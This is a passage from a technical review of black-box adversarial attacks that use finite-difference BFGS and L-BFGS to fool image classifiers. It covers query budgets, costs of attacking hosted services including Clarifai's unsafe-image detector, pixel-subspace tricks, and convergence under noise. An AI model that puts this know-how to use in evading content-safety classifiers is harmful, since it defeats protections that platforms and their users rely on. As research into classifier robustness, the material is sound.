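Foolbox's current list of attacks no longer includes either L-BFGS attack. Foolbox 2.3.0 listed both, and Foolbox 2.4.0 still had the approximate one under `foolbox.v1.attacks`. The developers then rewrote the toolbox from scratch for version 3, according to a copy of the changelog on the package-tracking site PyUp. Someone who wants a numerical L-BFGS search can install an old version or, more simply, pass the class loss to SciPy's L-BFGS-B routine and set the probing step explicitly.

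### Full BFGS on a limited number of pixels

Zhang and colleagues' LP-BFGS attack runs full BFGS, with true gradients, on k of an image's pixel values (a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608). It chooses them with Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each input contributed to a classifier's decision. For each pixel value, Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the class score along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images at that value. The attack changes only the k values with the highest scores.

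They tested it on two classifiers of small images from the CIFAR-10 collection and two of larger images from ImageNet, with 1,000 randomly selected images per evaluation. The searches were untargeted and ran for 200 iterations. For comparison, they restricted Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the Adam optimiser, to the same selected pixels. Both attacks used the same fixed weight on the class loss, c = 1,000.

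The results below are for ResNet-34, one of the ImageNet classifiers, with k = 1,000.

| Optimiser and loss | Success | Euclidean change | Average largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFGS, cross-entropy | 97.60% | 12.75 | 0.93 |
| BFGS, margin on log-probabilities | 87.22% | 2.69 | 0.33 |
| BFGS, margin on logits | 83.87% | 2.69 | 0.33 |
| Carlini and Wagner: Adam, margin on logits | 96.17% | 1.86 | 0.13 |

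BFGS with cross-entropy succeeded slightly more often than Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it changed the image nearly seven times as much. Spread over 1,000 values, the change was about 0.40 per value, compared with 0.06 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Most of this difference comes from the loss. The margin loss stops falling once the label changes, but cross-entropy keeps falling, so the search keeps changing the image, especially with a weight of 1,000. The classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.93 with cross-entropy and 0.29 with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

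When both optimisers used the same loss, a margin on logits, BFGS succeeded 12 percentage points less often than Adam and still made larger changes to the inputs. The test didn't include Adam with cross-entropy, so the small lead in the headline figure can't be credited to BFGS.

The 1.43-point gap between BFGS with cross-entropy and Carlini and Wagner's attack is also too small to mean much. BFGS's success rate differed by 3.35 points between the two margin losses, even though they are mathematically identical when the probabilities come from a softmax. Rounding errors or the selection of images can apparently shift the results by more than 1.43 points.

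BFGS did better in some of the other tests. On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, with k = 100, it succeeded 47.98% of the time with cross-entropy, compared with 42.22% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, with k = 20, BFGS succeeded 59.69% of the time with the best of its three losses, compared with 55.46%. At k = 100 on the same classifier, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded slightly more often, 98.54% of the time compared with 98.32%, and changed the images about half as much in Euclidean distance. The comparison also favours BFGS a little because it uses the best of three losses for BFGS and only one for its competitor.

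BFGS also took longer. For ResNet-34 with k = 1,000, Zhang and colleagues report average times of 5.55 milliseconds for BFGS with cross-entropy and 1.34 milliseconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack, a ratio of about four. The unit looks doubtful, because 200 iterations on a 34-layer network would normally take much longer, but the ratio doesn't depend on it.

So the evidence that curvature information helps on classifiers is weak, even with accurate gradients. But the tests compare the searches after a fixed number of iterations, and how quickly each one first succeeds matters more in a black-box search. If BFGS made the classifier give a wrong answer in far fewer iterations than Adam, it could still save queries despite ending with a larger change to the input.

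### The same search without gradients

Limiting the search to k values also reduces the number of queries, because each forward-difference gradient then needs only k + 1 queries. The last column below gives the calculated number of queries for 200 iterations, again assuming that the line search accepts every first step. The success rates are Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-34 with cross-entropy and true gradients.

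| Values changed (k) | Success, highest-scoring values | Success, random values | Queries with forward differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24.46% | 9.09% | 8,241 |
| 400 | 89.31% | 63.81% | 80,601 |
| 1,000 | 97.60% | 94.70% | 201,201 |

The results for random values matter most here, because selecting the best values requires gradients over the whole image. Estimating one such gradient by forward differences would take 196,609 queries, nearly as many as the entire search with k = 1,000. Integrated Gradients needs gradients at several points along its line, so with 20 points the selection alone would take almost 4 million queries.

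Choosing values at random takes no queries. It lowers the success rate by only 2.9 points at k = 1,000, but by 25.5 points at k = 400. A searcher who can make about 200,000 queries can therefore ignore how the values are chosen, while one limited to fewer would benefit from a way to find influential pixels that uses few queries.

The query numbers may be too high, because a searcher can stop as soon as the label changes instead of running all 200 iterations. The success rates may also be too high, because estimated gradients contain errors. Random selection has a further problem with images that have many completely black or white pixels, because the tanh substitution in LP-BFGS gives such pixels an infinite starting value. A searcher would need to exclude those pixels or use L-BFGS-B instead.

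### Small inputs

For an input of 20 numbers, such as a set of sensor readings or a row in a table, estimating a gradient takes 21 queries with forward differences or 40 with central differences. Both counts are small enough that the searcher can use central differences, which are more accurate. The same applies to a search over a short code that a separate program expands into a full input, if small changes in the code produce small changes in the input.

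With so few dimensions, the main difficulties come from the data rather than the number of queries. One column might hold an income in dollars and another a ratio between 0 and 1, so a probing step that suits one is the wrong size for the other. The searcher can first rescale the columns to similar ranges, which also gives BFGS a better starting matrix. A column of whole numbers or categories doesn't allow small steps, so the searcher has to hold it constant while searching over the others, and repeat the search for each value worth trying.

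Decision trees, which are often used for tabular data, divide the input space into regions and return a constant score within each. Small probing steps therefore give a slope of zero almost everywhere, as they do when a service returns only labels. Larger steps can detect a trend across several regions, but the function has no smooth curvature for BFGS to estimate.

### Searching for a class's typical input

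One can also search numerically for an input that represents a class, as Simonyan and colleagues did with true gradients. When only probabilities are available, one option is to minimise −log p_t(x) + λ‖x‖², where t is the class and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large values.

For example, BFGS can be run on the two-number classifier from earlier, p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x_1 − x_2))), with λ = 0.1 and a starting point of (0, 0), where p = 0.5 and the objective is 0.693. Central differences of −log p give a gradient of (−1, 0.5), so the first step leads to (1, −0.5). The objective there is 0.204 and the gradient is (0.048, −0.024). After one update, the next step leads to (0.954, −0.477), where the objective is 0.2019. The true minimum is 0.2013, at (0.917, −0.459), where p = 0.908. Reaching the third point took 11 queries, five at each of the first two points and one to check the third.

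The answer depends on the penalty as well as the classifier. Halving λ to 0.05 moves the minimum to (1.127, −0.564) and raises p to 0.944. Without a penalty there is no minimum, because p keeps rising as the input moves further in the same direction. The calculation doesn't take into account which inputs the classifier would normally receive, so the result may look nothing like a real member of the class. If real examples are available, replacing ‖x‖² with the squared distance from the average example keeps the search closer to plausible inputs and takes no extra queries.

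## How many queries does the search need?

A search over two inputs can finish within two dozen queries. A search over a picture takes thousands or millions, and nearly all of them go into estimating gradients. With forward differences, the total is approximately

queries = R × K × (n + t).

Each iteration takes n + t queries, where t is the average number of step lengths tried. Each run has K iterations, and the search makes R runs, one for each value of the weight c on the class loss. The formula leaves out the n + 1 queries at the starting point of each run.

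The table uses K = 50, t = 2 and R = 5. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The largest input is a 299 × 299 colour picture for the image classifier Inception v3. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) calls the query count of plain finite differences prohibitively large for this classifier.

| Input | n | One gradient | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
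| Digit picture | 784 | 785 | 39,300 | 196,500 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 3,073 | 153,700 | 768,500 |
| Inception v3 picture | 268,203 | 268,204 | 13.4 million | 67 million |

The line search accounts for only 100 of the 39,300 queries in a digit run, so using fewer queries there would barely reduce the total. But a line search that estimates a full gradient at every trial point, as SciPy's does, doubles the total if it makes two trials per iteration.

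The runs differ only in c, so the class loss has the same gradient at x0 in all of them. If every run starts at x0, the searcher can estimate that gradient once and reuse it. This saves only 4 gradients out of about 250, while using fewer values of c saves much more.

Ilyas and colleagues reported that in 2018 Clarifai's detector of unsafe images cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the five runs on digits would have cost about $470. A gradient for an Inception picture would have cost about $640, and five runs on pictures of that size about $161,000.

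### SciPy's evaluation limit

SciPy's default limit of 15,000 function evaluations covers about 19 gradients on a digit picture but only four on a CIFAR-10 picture. Four take 12,292 evaluations, and a fifth would bring the total to 15,365. Four gradients are far too few for L-BFGS to estimate the curvature well.

The search can also exceed the limit, because SciPy's source code compares the count with the limit only after each complete iteration. If the first step tried in every iteration succeeds, the CIFAR-10 run stops after four iterations, slightly over the limit. On an Inception picture, the first iteration can try up to 20 step lengths and estimate a full gradient at each. Including the starting point, that is up to 5.6 million evaluations before the first check.

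For 50 iterations with two trials each on a CIFAR-10 image, the searcher should set the `maxfun` option to at least 310,373. To enforce a strict budget, the searcher can count queries inside the function that calls the classifier and raise an error when the budget runs out. When a run exceeds `maxfun`, SciPy marks the result as unsuccessful even if the classifier already gives the desired label, so the final label is worth checking separately.

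### Parallel queries save time only

A searcher can submit the queries for a gradient estimate as one batch. Since version 1.16, SciPy has had a `workers` option for evaluating numerical derivatives in parallel.

Bhagoji and colleagues made about 200 queries per picture to Clarifai in roughly a minute, or 0.3 seconds per query. At that speed, one digit run of 39,300 queries would take 3.3 hours if the queries were sent one at a time. If the service accepted all 784 probing queries for a gradient at once, the run would need 50 batches and 100 line-search queries and would take about 45 seconds, though the number of queries and the bill would stay the same.

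Sending queries in parallel can save time but increase the total number. For example, a searcher can submit step lengths of 1, ½ and ¼ together instead of waiting to see whether the first one works, but if it does, the queries for the other two were unnecessary. Parallel queries also save little time if the service limits how many it answers per minute.

### Can a better algorithm avoid the factor n?

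An algorithm might learn a few useful directions early and reuse them, so that later steps take only a few queries each. Two papers from October 2026 prove limits on how many queries this can save. Both count the queries needed to reach a point where the gradient's length is at most ε.

The answer depends on two properties of the function. Let M be the largest curvature in any direction and Δ the most that f could still fall from its starting value. Together with ε, they give a measure of difficulty:

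T = MΔ/ε².

With exact gradients and a step length of 1/M, each step of gradient descent lowers f by at least ‖g‖²/(2M). While the gradient is longer than ε, each step therefore lowers f by more than ε²/(2M). The total decrease can't exceed Δ, so the search takes at most 2T steps. If each step uses a forward-difference gradient, the search needs at most about 2nT queries, ignoring errors in the estimates.

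For example, if the target class starts with a probability of 0.135, the cross-entropy loss is 2. The loss can't fall below 0, so Δ is at most 2. With M = 1 and ε = 0.2, T is 50 and gradient descent needs at most 100 steps. 100 steps take 78,500 queries for a digit picture and 26.8 million for an Inception picture.

*On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it makes random choices and receives exact function values. The lower bound is on the order of nB/ε² queries, where B is the smaller of MΔ and the square of the largest gradient length. When MΔ is smaller, the bound equals nT.

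The theorem applies only when ε is small enough and n is at least C·T·log(2 + T), where C is an unspecified constant. With T = 50, n must be at least 198C, so the theorem covers a digit picture only if C is below 4 and an Inception picture only if C is below about 1,350.

Halving ε makes T four times as large. If the returned values are random, Xia and Yuan's bound grows like n/ε⁴ instead, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. The pattern is similar for convex functions, where methods that use only function values typically match the accuracy dependence of gradient methods, but their query counts include an extra factor that depends on the dimension (*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, 2026).

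### Why the two costs multiply

Both proofs use a function with a series of hidden perpendicular directions. Each direction affects the function only after the search has moved far enough along the previous one, and the gradient stays longer than ε until the search has found them all. Each direction uses up a fixed amount of the available decrease Δ, so the number of directions that fit is proportional to T. Finding each one takes a number of queries proportional to n, so the total is proportional to nT.

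The argument is easiest to follow for a deterministic algorithm, whose next query depends only on the answers so far. Whoever constructs the function can therefore predict the queries and choose each hidden direction to be perpendicular to the points the algorithm has queried while looking for it. Those queries then give no information about the direction, and this can continue for about n/2 queries.

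*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) uses this argument to prove that the best deterministic method needs between nT/500 and 10nT queries in the worst case, provided T lies between 1 and n/log(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Coordinate finite differences, which change one input at a time, achieve the upper bound, so they are within a factor of 5,000 of optimal among deterministic methods. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm can also get exact slopes using one query each, so errors in finite differences do not explain it.

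Because the constants are so loose, the result describes how the number of queries grows but doesn't predict the total. In the example with T = 50, nT/500 is only 78 queries for a digit picture, a tenth of the number needed to estimate one gradient.

BFGS with coordinate differences is deterministic, so the theorem applies to it. Its curvature estimates can reduce the number of iterations on many functions, but they can't remove the factor of n on the hardest ones.

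### When the curvature is concentrated

Randomised methods can avoid the factor n if the function curves upwards strongly in only a few directions. Peng and colleagues assume that a single matrix bounds the Hessian from above wherever f is below its starting value. Downward curvature doesn't count, because the matrix is only an upper bound. Its largest curvature is at most M, and its trace, which is the sum of its curvatures in n perpendicular directions, is at most M·E, where E lies between 1 and n. An E of 200 could mean curvature M in 200 directions and none in the others, or a little curvature in every direction.

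The randomised method draws a Gaussian direction u, measures the slope s along it with two queries, and moves by −η·s·u, where η sets the step length. On average, the slope lowers f by η‖g‖², while curvature raises it by at most ½η²M(E + 2)‖g‖². The best choice is η = 1/(M(E + 2)), which lowers f on average by at least

‖g‖² / (2M(E + 2)).

This is 1/(E + 2) of the guaranteed decrease from an exact gradient step, but the step takes two queries instead of n + 1. In the worst case, E equals n and the method loses its advantage.

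If the method accepts only steps that lower f, it needs at most 12ET + 26T + 3 queries, a number that doesn't depend on n. Peng and colleagues also prove that, when ET is at most n, every randomised method needs on the order of ET queries. Deterministic methods need on the order of

n × min{T, √(ET)}

queries, up to a logarithmic factor. They can save some queries by reusing directions they have already found, but each new direction still takes about n queries. With E = 4 and T = 400, for example, √(ET) is 40, so reuse saves a factor of about 10 and leaves the factor n in place.

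For an Inception picture with T = 50 and E = 200, the randomised method needs at most 121,303 queries. Every deterministic method needs at least n = 268,203 queries on some function with the same E and T. The guarantee for coordinate differences is 10nT, or about 134 million queries.

Peng and colleagues also compared the methods on artificial functions. With n = 100,000, E = 4 and T = 8, coordinate central differences took 600,001 queries to reach the target, a deterministic search that reuses directions took 200,009, and the random two-point method took 38. The query count for finite-difference L-BFGS grew in proportion to n, as it did for the other deterministic methods.

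Under the theorem, a random method with a fixed seed counts as deterministic, because someone could construct a function to defeat that seed. When Peng and colleagues did this, the fixed-seed run never reached the target, but runs with new seeds reached it at least 17 times out of 20. Ordinary classifiers don't pose this problem, because nobody trains them to defeat a particular seed.

### What the bounds leave open for a real classifier

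A worst-case bound means that for every algorithm there is some function that takes that many queries. These proofs use functions built to make the useful directions hard to find, and a trained classifier may be much easier to search. A searcher usually doesn't know M, Δ and E, so they can't calculate the bound for a particular classifier.

We don't know how concentrated the curvature of a typical classifier's loss is with respect to the input pixels. Peng and colleagues estimated that E was below 15,000 for the language model GPT-2 during fine-tuning, but they measured curvature with respect to the model's 124 million weights, which tells us little about a classifier's inputs.

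The theorems also concern reaching a small gradient, whereas an adversarial search can stop as soon as the label changes. That may happen while the gradient is still large, and the search can also reach a point with a tiny gradient where the label hasn't changed. A trial on a few typical inputs is therefore a better guide to the query budget than the theorems.

### Searching over fewer variables

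Restricting the search to selected pixel values, as LP-BFGS does, saves queries. Another way to search over fewer variables is to let each one control many pixels:

x = x0 + Aw,

where w is a list of k numbers and A is a fixed matrix with n rows and k columns. BFGS then runs on w, and a forward-difference gradient takes k + 1 queries. The distance term becomes ‖Aw‖² and still takes no queries.

The simplest choice is to divide the pixels into groups and change all the pixels in a group together. Bhagoji and colleagues put 8 randomly chosen pixel values in each group. They query the classifier once with the whole group raised and once with it lowered, then assign the group's average slope to all 8 values. A digit picture has 98 groups, so a gradient takes 196 queries, compared with 1,568 for central differences on each value separately. A CIFAR-10 picture has 384 groups and takes 768 queries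 instead of 6,144.

The table shows their results for untargeted attacks with the margin loss on logits. The repeated attacks took 40 steps on digits and 10 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Success, every value separately | Queries | Success, groups of 8 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one step | 92.9% | 1,568 | 61.5% | 196 |
| Digits, repeated steps | 100% | 62,720 | 98.4% | 8,000 |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 86.0% | 6,144 | 66.8% | 768 |
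| CIFAR-10, repeated steps | 100% | 61,440 | 99.0% | 7,680 |

Grouping made single-step attacks much less successful but hardly affected multi-step ones. This is surprising because, if the 8 slopes in a random group are unrelated, the grouped estimate keeps on average only an eighth of the gradient's squared length and points about 69 degrees away from the true gradient. Later steps can apparently make up for the lost accuracy.

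The results may not carry over to BFGS. Bhagoji and colleagues' attack uses only the sign of each estimated slope and moves every pixel by the same amount, so it doesn't need accurate slopes. It also draws new groups for each gradient, so it can move pixels in different combinations over time. BFGS subtracts successive gradients, so it needs the same groups throughout a run. Keeping the groups fixed makes its gradients with respect to w accurate, but restricts the search to the same 98 or 384 directions.

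### Tiles, principal components and codes

*Prior Convictions* reports that neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to have similar gradients, so averaging over square tiles should lose less than averaging over random groups of pixels. Dividing an Inception picture into 13 × 13 pixel tiles gives 529 tiles, or 1,587 variables with three colours. A forward-difference gradient then takes 1,588 queries instead of 268,204. With 50 iterations and two trial steps each, a run takes about 79,000 queries instead of 13.4 million.

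Tiles have visible edges, which the searcher can avoid by varying a low-resolution picture, enlarging it smoothly and adding the result to x0. Neither method can change single pixels, so the smallest successful change may be larger than in a search over individual pixels.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a collection of pictures varies most. The searcher uses the first k of these directions as the columns of A and estimates the slope along each one. The collection must resemble the classifier's training data. Bhagoji and colleagues used 100 components for digits and 400 for CIFAR-10. Central differences take two queries per component, so each gradient takes 200 queries for digits and 800 for CIFAR-10.

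Principal components did better than random groups in single-step attacks, but not always in attacks with repeated steps. In targeted repeated-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, random groups succeeded 97% of the time and principal components 81%, with about 8,000 queries each. Taking a separate difference for each input value succeeded 100% of the time, with 61,440 queries. The directions in which pictures vary most are not necessarily the ones that change a classifier's answer most.

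The searcher can also replace the fixed matrix with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from that code. The searcher trains it on similar pictures and runs BFGS on the code, using the decoder, the part that does the reconstruction, to turn each code into a picture. The decoder runs on the searcher's computer, so only sending the decoded pictures to the classifier counts as a query. With a code of 64 numbers, a forward-difference gradient takes 65 queries. The reconstruction is rarely exact, so a search that must stay close to x0 should add to x0 only the difference between two decoded pictures.

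All these methods rely on the searcher choosing suitable variables in advance. If a function depends on only k combinations of its inputs, its E is at most k, and the randomised method needs fewer queries even when nobody knows which combinations matter. BFGS with finite differences gets a comparable reduction only if the chosen variables can express those combinations.

A poor choice of variables can greatly reduce the success rate against a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a digit classifier whose training included adversarial examples made for several other networks. Their iterative attack succeeded 96.4% of the time when it used a separate difference for each pixel, 51.0% when it used 100 principal components and 32.0% when it used random groups of 8 pixels. If a search over fewer variables fails, it is therefore worth repeating with more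 variables, or different ones, before concluding that the optimiser is at fault.

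## When does the search converge, and what makes it stop early?

A search can end without a useful answer even with plenty of queries and well-chosen variables. An optimiser converges when it reaches a point where the gradient is zero or close to it. BFGS provably converges on convex functions with exact gradients, but a neural network's class loss is usually not convex, and gradients estimated from queries are never exact. A run may also stop early because noise hides the changes BFGS has to measure, or because the outputs don't change at all.

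### What is proved for exact gradients

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strongly convex if its curvature is also at least some positive number μ in every direction. The objective in the two-number example is strongly convex because −log p is convex and the penalty adds a curvature of at least 1.

On strongly convex functions, BFGS converges superlinearly, which means the fraction of the previous error that remains after each iteration tends to zero. In the two-number example, the loss above the minimum fell to 22%, then 1.4%, then 0.1% of its previous value. The classical proofs didn't establish how many iterations this takes, and explicit rates for strongly convex functions have appeared only recently.

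Ding, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of the BFGS Method for Smooth Convex Optimization*, give an explicit bound that needs only ordinary convexity. With an Armijo-Wolfe line search, the shortest gradient among the first k iterations satisfies

min ‖g‖² ≤ MΔ · exp(Ψ/k) / (γk), where γ = c₁(1 − c₂).

As before, M is the largest curvature and Δ is the most that f can still fall. Ψ measures how far the starting matrix B is from M times the identity, and is zero if they are equal. If every point with a loss no higher than the starting loss lies within a fixed distance of a minimiser, the loss also approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/k.

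The constants make this bound far too loose to plan with. In the earlier example with T = MΔ/ε² = 50, gradient descent needed at most 100 steps. SciPy's defaults give γ = 0.00001, so the BFGS bound is 5 million iterations even with Ψ = 0. No choice of c₁ and c₂ raises γ above ¼, so the bound is never below 4T. The starting matrix can also raise the bound. For a digit picture with M = 10 and B = I, Ψ is about 1,100, and the exponential factor stays above e until iteration 1,100.

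The 1/k rate can't be improved for bounds that don't depend on the number of variables. Ding and colleagues construct a quadratic on which each BFGS step uncovers one new coordinate and leaves the gradient's length unchanged. With 784 variables, this continues for 783 iterations, or about 615,000 queries with forward differences, and the loss falls by the same small amount each time. BFGS does much better on ordinary functions. Berahas and colleagues note that the provable rate for L-BFGS is no better than for gradient descent, although L-BFGS is superior in practice.

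### Where the proof fails for a network

The proof uses convexity in one place, the inequality ‖y‖² ≤ M·sᵀy. On a nonconvex function, the gradient can change by a large y over a step s while the slope along the step hardly rises. For example, a function whose largest curvature is about 1 can produce s = (1, 0) and y = (0.01, 1). Then ‖y‖² is about 1 and sᵀy is 0.01, so the BFGS update adds a curvature of about 100 that the function doesn't have.

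The earlier loop's rule for discarding pairs limits this damage. If sᵀy ≥ ζ‖s‖‖y‖, then ‖y‖²/sᵀy is at most M/ζ, because ‖y‖ can't exceed M‖s‖. With ζ = 0.1, the added curvature is at most ten times the true maximum.

Without such safeguards, BFGS can fail to converge. *Technical results on the convergence of quasi-Newton methods for nonsmooth optimization* (Gebken, 2025) mentions smooth functions on which the iterates cycle forever between points where the gradient isn't zero. Researchers built these functions to defeat the method, so they don't show that BFGS is likely to cycle on a classifier's loss.

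The distance term can also restore convexity. Since ‖x − x0‖² has a curvature of 2 in every direction, the whole objective ‖x − x0‖² + c·f(x) is strongly convex if c times the strongest downward curvature of f is less than 2. But a c that small may not be enough to change the label.

### A minimum that leaves the label unchanged

BFGS can converge to an input that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class. Suppose the penalty in the two-number example is five times as strong. The minimum then moves to (0.247, 0.969), where the target's probability is only 0.383. BFGS reports success at that point, but the classifier still predicts the other class. Because the objective is convex, every starting point leads to the same minimum, so only a weaker penalty, or equivalently a larger c, will help.

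The same run also discards a successful input. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start, so the first trial point is again (1.462, 0.269), where the target's probability is 0.93. The line search rejects this point because the penalty there is large. Saving inputs takes no extra queries, so the search should keep every queried input that gets the desired label, including rejected ones, along with its distance from x0.

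With a nonconvex loss, the search can also settle in a local minimum where the label hasn't changed. A search from a new starting point may then succeed with the same c.

### How noise corrupts curvature

Suppose each estimated gradient is within ε_g of the true one. The difference y is then wrong by up to 2ε_g, and a curvature measured over a step s is wrong by up to

2ε_g/‖s‖.

The table shows the effect in one dimension for a true curvature of 2 and ε_g = 0.01.

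| Step length | Largest error in curvature | Range of measured curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.98 to 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 0.001 | 20 | −18 to 22 |

BFGS discards a negative curvature measurement but accepts a positive one, even if it is far off. If the true curvature is 2, a measurement of 22 makes the next step 11 times too short. A shorter step makes the next measurement even less reliable, so the errors can compound. A measurement of 0.02 would make the next step 100 times too long, and the line search would have to shorten it.

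In *A Noise-Tolerant Quasi-Newton Algorithm for Unconstrained Optimization*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2020) ran BFGS on an easy test problem called ARWHEAD and added random errors of up to 0.001 to each entry of the gradient. The ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures in the BFGS matrix grew enormously, which it didn't do without the errors, and the line search began to return tiny steps.

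For a digit picture with forward differences and M = 1, ε_g is at most 0.014 for 32-bit outputs and 4.0 for a noise level of 0.005, according to the error bounds given earlier. Over a step of length 0.1, the estimated curvature could be wrong by 0.27 in the first case and by 79 in the second.

Noise in the function values can stop the line search even if the gradient is exact. For example, if the service rounds f(x) = 1 + x² to two decimals, it returns 1.00 at x = 0.05, where the true value is 1.0025. It also returns 1.00 at the minimum, so no step produces the strict decrease that the Armijo condition requires. The search gets stuck anywhere within 0.07 of the minimum. SciPy's BFGS routine reports this failure as a loss of precision, which may only mean that the outputs are too coarse for further progress.

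### Recovering from a failed line search

The finite-difference L-BFGS method of Berahas and colleagues treats a failed line search as a problem to diagnose. It allows only a few trial steps, then runs a recovery procedure:

1. It measures the noise again along the search direction and computes a new probing step. If this differs greatly from the old one, the method stays where it is and estimates the gradient again with the new step.
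2. If the two probing steps are similar, it tries a very short move along the search direction, of length h, and accepts the move if it satisfies the Armijo condition.
3. If that fails, it compares the value there with the current value and with the lowest value found while probing for the gradient. It moves to whichever of the two new points is lowest, provided that it improves on the current point.
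4. If neither does, it measures the noise along a random direction and chooses the probing step again.

Using the best probing point takes no extra queries, since the method has already evaluated it. Measuring the noise takes about six queries for a deterministic function, and estimating the second derivative takes up to four more. The whole procedure therefore takes at most about ten queries, compared with 785 to estimate one gradient for a digit image.

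The researchers tested the method on 49 standard problems with 2 to 100 variables, adding random and deterministic noise of several sizes. It needed roughly as many function evaluations as a trust-region method that fits quadratic models. Its performance deteriorated substantially without the recovery procedure, especially when the noise was proportional to the function value, because the right probing step then changed during the run. Rounded probabilities cause a similar problem, because the resulting error in −log p depends on p.

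The accompanying proof covers a simpler method, with H = I and a strongly convex function. For a fixed step length of at most 1/M, the loss approaches a level no more than

ε_g²/(2μ)

above its minimum, and the remaining excess shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. With μ = 1 and the gradient errors calculated above for a digit picture, this level is 0.0001 for 32-bit outputs and 7.8 for a noise level of 0.005. A cross-entropy loss of 7.8 corresponds to a target probability of 0.0004, so in the second case the guarantee is worthless.

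### Measuring curvature over a longer distance

Since the error in curvature is 2ε_g/‖s‖, the obvious remedy is a longer s. Xie, Byrd and Nocedal (2019), in *Analysis of the BFGS Method with Errors*, separate the step the search takes from the step it uses to measure curvature. If the line search returns a step shorter than some length l, the search still takes that step. But it computes y from the gradient at a point a distance l along the same direction. If

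l > 2ε_g/μ,

every measured curvature is positive, and none exceeds M + 2ε_g/l. The method needs one extra gradient each time it lengthens a step.

For a digit picture with μ = 1, l must exceed 0.027 with 32-bit outputs and 7.9 with a noise level of 0.005. The longest move between two digit pictures, from all black to all white, is 28. A step of 7.9 would often leave the allowed range of brightness, and even if it didn't, the curvature that far away may be quite different.

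Xie and colleagues prove that a strongly convex loss falls at a linear rate, up to an allowance of 2ε_f, until the search enters a region where noise dominates. After that, the loss never exceeds the highest value in that region by more than 2ε_f. They tested the method with l = 400 on a four-variable quadratic with curvatures of 0.01, 1, 100 and 10,000, and with errors of up to 1 in both the function and the gradient. In 20 runs, the loss quickly fell to around the noise level. The method first lengthened a step at iteration 8, and the estimated Hessian remained accurate afterwards.

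The theorem is much weaker than this result. Its region grows as the worst angle between the search direction and −g approaches 90 degrees, and the bound on that angle depends exponentially on M. With the test's constants, the region contains the starting point, where the gradient's length is about a billion. Measuring the loss in different units shrinks the region considerably, but it remains far larger than the one the runs reached.

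There is also a practical difficulty, because l depends on μ, which a searcher rarely knows. Shi and colleagues replace the fixed length with a test of the measured slopes. They lengthen the measuring step βd until

(g(x + βd) − g(x))ᵀd ≥ 2(1 + c₃)·ε_g·‖d‖.

Noise can account for at most 2ε_g‖d‖ of the left-hand side, so the rest must come from the true curvature. With c₃ = 1, the measured curvature along d is between 2/3 and 2 times the true curvature. A larger c₃ makes the measurement more accurate but requires taking it further from the current point.

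Their line search starts with one step length for both moving and measuring the change in slope. If the change in slope fails the test, the line search uses separate lengths. It divides the moving length by 10 until the move lowers the loss enough, and doubles the measuring length until the test succeeds. In their experiments, lengthening took only one to three extra gradients, which is 785 to 2,355 queries for a digit picture. A black-box searcher can use fewer because the test needs only the slope along d, which takes two queries per trial length. The searcher then needs a full gradient only at the final length.

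This version has the same kind of guarantee for strongly convex functions, for both BFGS and L-BFGS. It still needs ε_g, but not μ. Lengthening can also fail where the function is so flat along d that the slope never changes enough, and the method then stops lengthening after a set number of trials.

Skipping the update whenever the test fails takes no extra queries, but Xie and colleagues object that the search may then never build a useful Hessian. Despite that drawback, skipping seems a sensible first choice for a picture, where each gradient takes 785 queries. Lengthening is worth adding if most updates fail the test.

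### Averaging random noise

If a service returns slightly different scores each time for the same input, repeating queries reduces the noise. Bollapragada and Wild choose the number of repetitions from the gradient itself. They average S gradient estimates and increase S until

variance of one estimate / S ≤ θ²·‖average gradient‖²,

where the variance is the average squared length of the error. Suppose the variance is 4 and θ is ½. When the gradient's length is 1, S must be 16, which for a digit picture means 12,560 queries. When the length has fallen to 0.1, S must be 1,600, or 1.26 million queries. Averaging is therefore affordable early in a search and quickly becomes unaffordable near a minimum.

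Their method also reuses random numbers, which is possible with the searcher's own simulation but usually not with a hosted classifier. Averaging doesn't reduce rounding error in a fixed network, because the same input gives the same error every time.

### A guarantee for nonconvex losses

The noise-tolerant methods above have proofs only for strongly convex functions. Hamaguchi, Marumo and Takeda (2026), in *Practical Regularized Quasi-Newton Methods with Inexact Function Values*, drop that condition. Their search direction is

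d = −(B + νI)⁻¹g, with ν ≥ 0.

A larger ν shortens the step and turns it towards −g. The method uses ν = 0, an ordinary quasi-Newton step, only while the returned loss keeps improving by more than its possible error. Otherwise it sets ν from the lengths of past gradients, which are unaffected by errors in the function values. It keeps B within fixed limits by discarding or altering unsuitable secant pairs and adding a small multiple of the identity.

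The number of iterations needed to reach a gradient of length ε grows at most like 1/ε², even if the errors in the function values never shrink. However, the proof assumes exact gradients, so it suits someone who can back-propagate but computes the loss in low precision. A black-box searcher estimates gradients from the function values, so errors in the values also cause errors in the gradients.

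| Method | Functions covered | Errors allowed | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: standard BFGS | convex | none | gradient of length ε within about 1/ε² iterations |
| Berahas and colleagues: H = I | strongly convex | values and gradients | linear convergence to a noise-dependent level |
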